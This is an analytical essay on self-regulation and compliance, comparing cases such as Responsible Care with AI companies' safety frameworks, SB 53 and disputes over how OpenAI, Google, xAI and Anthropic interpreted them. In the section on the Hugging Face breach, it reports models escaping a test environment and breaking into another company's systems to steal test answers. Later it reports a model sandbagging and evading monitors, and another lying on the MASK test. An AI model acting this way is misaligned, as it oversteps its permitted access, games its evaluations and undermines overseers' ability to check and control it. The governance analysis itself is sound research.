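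The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association set up in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public tended to blame the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The association also hoped to avoid new regulation, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

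Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, with its six codes and more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met this by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

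King and Lenox had unusually good data for testing the programme, because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then calculated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size and industry. They classed a plant as dirty for its type if it released more than that.

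Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirtier or larger, operated in dirtier lines of business, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could have truthfully reported progress while falling behind non-members.

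The slower progress might have been another selection effect, since firms with stubborn pollution problems may have joined to get help. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between firms. The effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This kind of analysis relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox concluded with some confidence that the programme had not sped up members' progress, but they were less confident that it had slowed that progress.

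Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, approached the problem differently, with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons why a firm might join that had nothing to do with the particular plant they were studying. An earlier draft of their paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does nothing directly to pollution in Louisiana. Any change there that follows from this kind of membership is therefore more likely to be an effect of the programme. (The method fails if Dow copies its cleaner equipment from one plant to the other, and the researchers ran statistical checks for this.)

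By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. One possible reason, which King and Lenox had suggested, is that members felt less outside pressure once they could point to their membership.

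The programme's record on accidents seems to be better than its record on pollution. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership made accidents less likely, although the size of the effect varies several-fold with the method. Perhaps members did better on accidents because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. In 2005 the association began to require outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of this requirement on members' emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on their accidents.

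Article VIII and Responsible Care attracted such different members partly because Article VIII was harder to join. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, distinguishes the demands of joining, which screen out insincere parties, from the consequences of breaking a commitment, which constrain parties afterwards. Countries usually had to reform before the IMF would encourage them to sign Article VIII. To join Responsible Care, a chemical firm only had to belong to its trade association and report on itself, so a poor performer could join as easily as a good one.

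### Who signed the AI pledges

The AI pledges were about as easy to join as Responsible Care. Companies didn't have to pass a test or an audit before signing the White House or Seoul commitments, and six of the Seoul signers missed the deadline for the one document they had promised. Signing is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful.

Even so, some of the selection resembles what happened with Article VIII. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before companies in Seoul promised to write them, so that part of the promise required little change from Anthropic. The early White House signers may have scored higher for the same reason, as Wang and colleagues suspected. The organisers may also have approached companies they expected to agree, much as the IMF did.

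It's harder to say whether any company joined for cover. The motive is plausible, because AI companies also share a reputation and want to avoid strict regulation, but we have no equivalent of the toxic-release data to show whether the less careful ones were more eager to sign. The signers do resemble the members of Responsible Care in other ways. They include the largest and best-known companies in the field and those with the most capable models, which could also do the most damage.

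This makes a simple comparison of signers with non-signers unreliable in both directions. Large, prominent companies publish more, so comparing safety documents would probably make the pledges look more effective than they are. These companies also have more users and more powerful models, so comparing harmful incidents could make the pledges look useless or even harmful.

A fair comparison would need companies of similar size and ability, in the same country, that differed mainly in whether they had signed. Few such companies exist, because almost every leading Western developer signed the Seoul commitments, including xAI, which had stayed out of the White House commitments. The closest comparison is in China, where Z.ai signed in Seoul but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Z.ai had still not published its promised framework by mid-2026, and the Future of Life Institute graded it higher than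 DeepSeek but almost the same as Alibaba. There is little sign that the promise changed Z.ai's conduct, though three companies are far too few to settle the matter.

Comparing each company with its own past would be more practical. A researcher would establish when each practice began and credit the pledge only with those that started around the time of signing or later. The count of White House commitments doesn't allow this comparison because it has no earlier measurement. The baseline should go back at least a year before the signature, in case a company changed its behaviour to prepare for signing. Tracking similar practices that the company never promised would also help. Suppose a company began checking for insider threats, which it had promised to do, and at about the same time strengthened its protection for whistleblowers, which it hadn't promised. A general change of attitude would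 then be a more likely explanation than the pledge.

Laws allow another kind of comparison, because a company can't simply decline to be covered. A researcher could compare developers just above SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds with those just below. However, there may be only a handful of companies near the thresholds, and some might deliberately stay under them. Each developer also still chooses how much its own framework demands, so one form of selection remains.

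## What happens when the obliged party writes and interprets the rule

A company that writes its own safety rule usually also decides what the rule means and when to change it. Between August 2025 and September 2026, critics accused xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of using that freedom to avoid inconvenient parts of their safety frameworks. The companies usually had an answer, and some of their readings of the text were plausible, but no outsider had the authority to decide who was right before the company released the model.

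### Why policy and practice drift apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard account of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. A school hires certified teachers and follows an approved curriculum partly because parents and officials wouldn't otherwise accept it as a school. When these expectations conflict with the daily work, the organisation can decouple the two by keeping the formal structure and letting its staff carry on as before. It then has a reason to avoid close inspection. This doesn't require dishonesty, because managers and outsiders can assume in good faith that people are doing their jobs.

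In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac used six years of data on large American companies to study when firms announce share buybacks but don't carry them out. Investors tend to welcome news that a company will buy back its own shares, but the announcement doesn't oblige it to buy any. Companies were more likely not to follow through if their top executives had more power over the board, if they had previously failed to carry out policies they had adopted, or if they had ties to other companies that had. Such companies were probably a minority, since Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach found in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998) that, within three years of announcing a buyback, firms bought an average of 74 to 82 percent of the shares announced.

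Given the finding about executives, it may matter who can overrule an AI company's safety staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group advises whether a model is safe enough to release. The company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to reject them.

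In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman studied how firms respond to vague laws. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed good intentions but left managers much of their old discretion. In later work, Edelman and colleagues found that federal judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped to decide what the law required of them.

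AI companies can reach the same result more directly. Under SB 53, a developer can change its legal duty by rewriting its framework. If it only reinterprets the framework, a court could still disagree with its reading, but only if someone brought a case.

### OpenAI and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to a table in the framework, OpenAI must then have tighter security, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

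The dispute arises from a condition that appears in the column explaining the risks but not in the neighbouring column of requirements. In the risk column, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its technical safeguards could undermine its control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that High cybersecurity capability alone triggered the misalignment safeguards for internal use, but OpenAI had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its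 coding models for five months, but acknowledged that this monitoring was done after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has brought most of the complaints in this section, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by skipping a required safeguard. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, because the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and internal experts agreed that the model lacked it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

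The critics' reading fits the text better, though not decisively. An explanation of risks is an odd place to put an exemption. But the explanation does show what the safeguards were for, and a misaligned model that can't work alone for long is less dangerous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the 2025 text, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but adds "probably". Another passage of the framework calls for a misalignment report on any model rated High in any tracked category. Taken literally, it would have covered earlier models OpenAI had rated High for biology. But the passage appears in a table as a response to long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI's reading.

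OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy, but it took that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, both readings of the framework would have required the safeguards.

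OpenAI could have avoided the argument by publishing what it meant by the clause before it had a model the clause might cover, as the Midas Project also pointed out. A recognised test of long-range autonomy would also have helped. Once the model was out, California's Attorney General had to decide whether to sue, and his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face breach and the meaning of "Critical"

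In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several experts interviewed for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold.

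A model can meet the definition of Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

For a model at this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

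Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models were Critical on a plain reading. But he accepted that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the models might not have used the most serious kind of exploit, which gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The definition's alternative criterion doesn't mention severity, but somebody would still have to decide whether the attack was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target.

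OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after its review. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it did not specifically mention the unreleased model's rating.

That announcement was mainly about Astra, a different model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI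 rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, and released the model two days later.

The pauses were expensive, and they show that the threshold affected what OpenAI did. It's less clear that they satisfied the framework, which requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August, and the 2025 text didn't specify any safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewriting was still under way.

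By September, OpenAI had concluded that the safeguards it had written for Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it lifted its own pause. It supported this conclusion with test results. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests from users trying to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders couldn't compare these results with a standard that OpenAI had set in advance.

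OpenAI could have settled the July dispute by putting the unreleased July model through the tests it used to assess Astra and publishing the results. In those expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser's protective sandbox and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. These results are close to the kind of evidence Johnston thought might be necessary.

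The breach also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, so Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring hadn't covered every internal run in which a model used tools. After retrospective tests, it also believed that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach, but it hadn't applied them to this internal test. The February reading didn't necessarily cause the gap, since one cybersecurity test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment", but the disputed clause was meant to address this sort of danger.

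### Which models a rule covers

A company can also avoid a rule by deciding that it doesn't apply to a particular model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account of two such cases.

Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later said that it had also carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the launch was safe.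 A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

The inference is plausible, but it relies largely on timing. A higher puzzle score doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous, and some of the improvement may come from the longer reasoning. But Google's clause covers any material increase in performance, and it would be hard to call this one immaterial. Google's second answer suggests that it did test the update, which would leave only the complaint that it didn't publish the results. Google could have settled the matter by naming the underlying model and publishing dated evaluations. A numerical definition of "material" would have made the dispute less likely.

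xAI did have a number. By Gallagher's account, its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

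A numerical limit defines how much lying is too much, but not which models have to be tested. xAI's explanation would be much more convincing if its framework had included an exception for coding models before the company needed one. The limit was also lenient. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied in 49 percent of the test cases and still passed, so xAI could release it without breaking its promise.

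### One document for the law and another for everything else

SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to make the frameworks they show the state less demanding. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched capabilities with specific safeguards. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, presented the older policy as voluntary and able to go beyond the law's requirements. It could have named that policy as its legal framework if it had wanted the state to be able to enforce its more detailed promises.

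OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy on the most serious risks. The two documents overlap but differ in important ways.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
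| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, defined in almost the same words |
| Consequence of excessive risk | At Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy the model unless further measures sufficiently reduce the risk |

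The legal document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, but it doesn't contain the instruction to halt development. The closest equivalent is a provision allowing OpenAI to approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable.

This probably affects enforcement. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, after the second document appeared, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. A lawyer might still argue that the law covers both documents, because OpenAI wrote that they "together describe" its practices. If that argument fails, California can't enforce OpenAI's most demanding promise, which is in the Preparedness Framework.

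In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring the legal document too, alleging that it hadn't assigned risk tiers to any major model released since May, including Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach and the legal document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

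The Midas Project reads the document as a promise to give every new model a tier in each of the four categories, but the wording is looser than that. OpenAI commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and hasn't defined any for harmful manipulation. But it also says that it reviews the tiers in every category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it documents the results of its assessments in a report on each model. If OpenAI followed that process, it should have made at least some tier judgements it could publish.

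The missing cyber tier makes little practical difference, because Astra's Critical rating uses nearly the same definition as Tier 3. The missing tier for loss of control matters more. One sign of Tier 2 in that category is that a model can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without being caught, and could sometimes evade monitors when told to carry out sabotage. A tier would record whether OpenAI judged this to be reliable evasion. OpenAI could have settled the complaint by adding one line per category to Astra's system card, with a reason wherever it didn't think a tier was practicable.

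A company has a reasonable argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance framework. Coglianese and Lazer's model implies that penalties for breaking a plan discourage ambitious planning, so a company allowed only one framework might delete its best promises. A separate voluntary policy lets it keep them, but an auditor who checks only the legal document will learn little about those promises. Gallagher expects Anthropic to pass such an audit, because it designed its compliance framework to be easy to follow.

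### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, the company released version 3.0, which dropped that commitment.

Gallagher quotes two explanations from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while rivals carried on. Karnofsky didn't believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

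The pressure Karnofsky described can affect honest people. Suppose a company's tests leave a 40 percent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and crossing it means a six-month pause. Staff who conclude that the model has crossed it will face demands for more and better tests and a second opinion, while those who conclude that it hasn't will probably get a launch date. Even if nobody lies, the company will examine a finding that requires a pause more closely than one that allows a launch.

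One remedy is to make the judgement less burdensome for the company, as Anthropic did by removing the pause. Another is to have someone else make the judgement, or to impose the same burden on every competitor. Gallagher favours changing the wider system, and argues that the policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They thought that investors and suppliers of computing power would pressure even a safety-minded company to behave like any other business.

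The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, calling the retreat by Anthropic and other companies a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but credited it with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits.

Anthropic and its critics largely agree that competition makes it hard for one company to keep a promise to pause, but they disagree about whether the promise was still worth having. If Anthropic was never going to pause, dropping the commitment at least gave the public a more accurate idea of what to expect. It was also more open than keeping a strict rule and quietly reinterpreting it. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection, because that is when the promise matters most.

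The change could be a considered judgement about policy if none of Anthropic's models was near a threshold without adequate safeguards, but if one was, it looks more like a way to avoid pausing. An assessment of its latest models against the old thresholds, checked by an outsider and published alongside version 3.0, would have helped readers judge which explanation was more likely.

OpenAI's pause that August is some evidence against Kaplan's view, since the company stopped important training at considerable cost while its rivals could continue. But a two-week pause after a public scandal is much easier to sustain than one with no end date. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards under some conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards.

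SB 53 would have done little to prevent Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had designated a different document under the law, and companies can weaken even the designated document if they publish the change.

### The case for letting companies revise their rules

Companies defend this freedom by arguing that nobody yet knows how best to measure or control the risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the company's framework a "living document". METR notes that developers may update their policies as they understand the risks better and improve their tests. Gallagher discusses Dean Ball's argument that, for a similar reason, SB 53's lack of prescribed content is arguably a strength.

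OpenAI's changes to its cybersecurity tests support this argument. In July 2025, the company revised its set of hacking challenges and removed tasks that had become trivial or didn't test meaningful abilities. It has also repeatedly added scenarios to a test in which models attack a simulated computer network. If its framework had permanently required the original tests, OpenAI would have had to keep using some that could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

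Revisions can also add protections. In 2025, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate risk category in its framework, although the same revision dropped persuasion. In August 2026, the company extended its monitoring beyond what the existing framework required, before it had finished rewriting the framework. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being checked.

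But an outside body can hold the power to revise the rules a company must follow. Gallagher compares AI frameworks with American accounting standards, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes and updates under the oversight of a federal regulator, so a company can't rewrite them to improve its own accounts. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods of achieving them. Gallagher acknowledges that no such institution exists yet.

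Immature science is also a better reason for changing a test than for changing what happens when a model fails it. OpenAI had good scientific reasons to replace obsolete hacking challenges. It may have been right that misalignment safeguards matter mainly for models with long-range autonomy, but it could have clarified this before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. xAI did not need better science to write down an exception for coding models. Kaplan cited competition as the reason Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause.

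## When organisations lack the means to comply

OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It may have been avoiding an inconvenient rule, or it may not have known how to measure the autonomy its own rule referred to. The managerial school of treaty scholars expects most failures to comply to come from the second kind of problem, a lack of capacity. Studies of governments and factories partly support this view. Organisations with more capacity tend to comply better, but many fail to do things they plainly could. Frontier AI companies could fix most of their shortages by spending more or waiting longer, with measurement the main exception.

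### Four shortages

Suppose a bakery's safety plan promises to keep flour dust at a safe level, because the dust damages lungs and can explode. The owner means it, but she could still break the promise for any of these reasons:

- She is short of money and staff. She does the weekly inspection herself, and when a baker is ill she spends that morning at the ovens.
- She doesn't know what the rule requires. She inspects the mixing room but has never realised that the rule also covers the storeroom.
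- Her safety manager lacks authority. He finds a broken extractor fan, but only the production manager can stop the line, and there is an order to deliver by noon.
- Nobody can measure the dust. Without an instrument, the staff can't tell a safe level from a dangerous one.

Each shortage needs its own remedy. A grant would pay for another baker, but the storeroom would stay dusty until someone explained the rule. Lack of authority is an unusual case, because the bakery as a whole could comply. The safety manager wants to stop the line but lacks the authority, and the production manager, who has it, doesn't want to.

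Small firms often lack several of the things they need to comply. Since 1992 Norway has required employers to run their own internal control, which means finding their hazards, planning how to deal with them and keeping records. Per Øystein Saksvik, Hans Torvatn and Kjell Nytrø reviewed the first decade in *Systematic Occupational Health and Safety Work in Norway* (2003), and found that small firms were slow to adopt the system and lagged behind large ones. A lack of staff and knowledge is the natural explanation, since a five-person workshop rarely employs anyone who can write a risk assessment. The owner may also doubt that an inspector will ever come, or that paperwork would add much when everyone can already see the hazards.

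### Capacity and power in the European Union

Members of the European Union have to put much of its law into effect themselves, by passing and applying national laws. Some break European law much more often than others. In *Obstinate and Inefficient. Why Member States Do Not Comply with European Law*, Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) used more than 6,300 violations from 1978 to 1999 to find out why (dates from an earlier version of the study, Börzel, Dudziak and colleagues, 2007).

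The researchers tested whether states break European law when they can get away with it, when they lack the capacity to comply, or when they don't accept it as legitimate. A model combining the first two, power and capacity, worked best. Politically powerful states were the most likely to violate European law, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best.

Comparing states of similar power helps to isolate the effect of capacity. Britain and Germany complied much better than France and Italy, whose administrations the researchers described as less efficient and more corrupt. The comparison covers only four countries, which also differ in other ways, and a count of violations misses any that nobody noticed. Still, the result is hard to explain with a single cause, because an efficient bureaucracy helped even powerful states comply, while power made violations more likely.

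Börzel later added political controversy to the explanation in *Why noncompliance*. She found that violations were concentrated in areas where the EU tries to protect citizens' rights. Inefficient officials alone wouldn't produce that pattern unless such laws are harder to administer.

### Building health systems under a treaty

Sometimes the obligation itself is to acquire capacity. The International Health Regulations require 196 states to be able to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks. This takes laboratories, surveillance systems and trained staff, and a country without a suitable laboratory can't identify a virus, however willing it is to comply. Most states missed the original 2012 deadline.

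Every state must score its own capacities each year (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*). A state can also invite outside experts to score them, ideally every four or five years. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* compared the two sets of scores for 93 states between 2016 and 2023, using 1,445 pairs of scores for the same capacity in the same state and year.

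States scored themselves higher overall than the outside experts did. The gap was widest for capacities in the upper middle of the scale, where it may be hardest to judge whether a system that exists on paper also works. By 2022 and 2023, the average self-assessed and expert scores no longer differed significantly for 25 of the 28 capacities.

That agreement suggests that states' self-scores can be a fair guide to what they are unable to do. This may not hold for every state, because those that invite outside experts may also score themselves most carefully. The earlier gap is harder to interpret. If officials had simply misjudged their own systems, they should have scored them too low about as often as too high. They consistently scored them too high, which looks more like optimism or flattery.

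### Telling inability from unwillingness

An organisation that didn't want to comply will often say that it couldn't. An outsider can't see its intentions but can look for other evidence.

| Evidence | Points to inability | Points to unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| Similar work that earns money | It does this badly too | It does this well |
| Organisations with similar means | They fail as well | They comply |
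| Its mistakes about the rule | Some create extra work for it | They all save it work |
| When it raised the problem | Before the deadline, with a request for help | After someone caught it |
| An offer of help | It accepts and then complies | It refuses, or accepts and changes nothing |
| The option of stopping the activity | It stops until it can comply | It carries on |

The last row matters most for safety rules, because an organisation needs much less capacity to stop work than to comply. A bakery that can't measure its dust can still turn off the mixers. But none of this evidence is conclusive, because a bakery that keeps its mixers running may be facing bankruptcy, and a duty that is expensive to fulfil is often also difficult.

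### American agencies and their AI duties

Since 2022, researchers and auditors have tracked whether US agencies carry out the many AI duties the government has given them. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) divided two executive orders and a statute into 45 duties and searched for public evidence that agencies had carried them out. Although they read ambiguous duties in the agencies' favour, they could confirm that agencies had carried out only about 27 percent. Agencies had missed the deadline for another 16 percent, and the researchers couldn't tell whether agencies had complied with the remaining 58 percent.

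Many agencies failed to comply even when they only had to publish a document. Five of the 41 agencies that apparently had to publish a plan for regulating AI had done so, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. Twenty-one of 37 large agencies had not published the required inventory of how they used AI.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed agencies' failures on a lack of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague mandates. But they counted what agencies published, not how many experts the agencies employed, so they inferred most of this explanation from the failures themselves.

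The evidence for a shortage of knowledge is more direct. The duty to write a regulatory plan applied only to agencies designated by a White House committee. The researchers asked a member of that committee which agencies it had designated and got no answer. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the White House science office still hadn't told agencies whether they were designated. GAO recommended that the office send out a list, and the office disagreed. Some agencies may therefore not have known whether they had to write a plan, but only because another office wouldn't tell them.

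The same audit found that ten of 23 major agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, so compliance was feasible for at least some. GAO made 35 recommendations to fix the gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (May 2026) found that 73 of the 82 AI applications the Department of Agriculture was running had never received the security authorisation that the department requires before any computer system goes into use. The department's inspector general attributed this to a decision to put deployment ahead of controls. Ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation, since the regulation dates from 2014 and the other nine applications had authorisation. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published an AI strategy on time,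 but had not updated its policies or put the required safeguards on its riskiest uses. In response to the audit, it agreed to let the chief AI officer approve or reject purchases that involve AI, which would address a lack of authority.

The Small Business Administration seems to have failed to comply because it was disorganised. Agencies have had duties to list their AI uses since 2020, but it published its first inventory in March 2026. From 2021 to 2023, its officials believed they had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). In 2024 they had an inventory but didn't publish it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials said they couldn't work out why, because staff had left and records were missing. The agency only had to post the inventory online, but it seems to have had nobody assigned to do so.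 GAO recommended that it define who was responsible.

By April 3, 2026, federal agencies had to put minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI, such as tools that help decide who gets a public service, or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard records for 90 applications and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. The Department of Energy relabelled two office assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them. The relabelling may well have been correct, but it also saved the department work.

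The Department of Homeland Security had a better excuse than most agencies, because a partial government shutdown had restricted its operations for more than 50 days. FedScoop (2026) reported that the department missed the deadline but had filled in most of its records some months later, which is roughly what one would expect from an agency short of staff. However, agencies had known about the deadline for a year, and the previous administration had introduced similar safeguards in March 2024, so the shutdown can explain only part of the delay.

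### Training at Nike's suppliers

If a lack of capacity causes violations, building capacity should reduce them. Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2017), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, tested this in more than 300 clothing factories that supplied Nike from 11 developing countries. Nike already inspected these factories and could stop buying from those that broke its labour code. The threat of losing orders had produced limited improvement across the industry, partly because buyers often continued to order from factories that kept breaking the rules.

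Nike also offered some suppliers training in lean production, a way of organising factories that Nike adapted from Toyota. Managers spent eight weeks at a training centre in Sri Lanka, and their factories paid tuition. The managers then reorganised one production line as a pilot and later extended the method to others. Workers learned to inspect their own output and to signal a problem to the whole line. The training didn't cover labour standards.

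Nike's auditors graded each factory from A to D on labour standards, where a C or D meant a serious or critical violation, such as underpaying workers. The researchers compared grade changes at factories that adopted lean production with those at other factories over the same period. Adoption made a C or D 15 percentage points less likely. The improvement grew over time and became statistically clear about 18 months after Nike certified a factory's first lean line.

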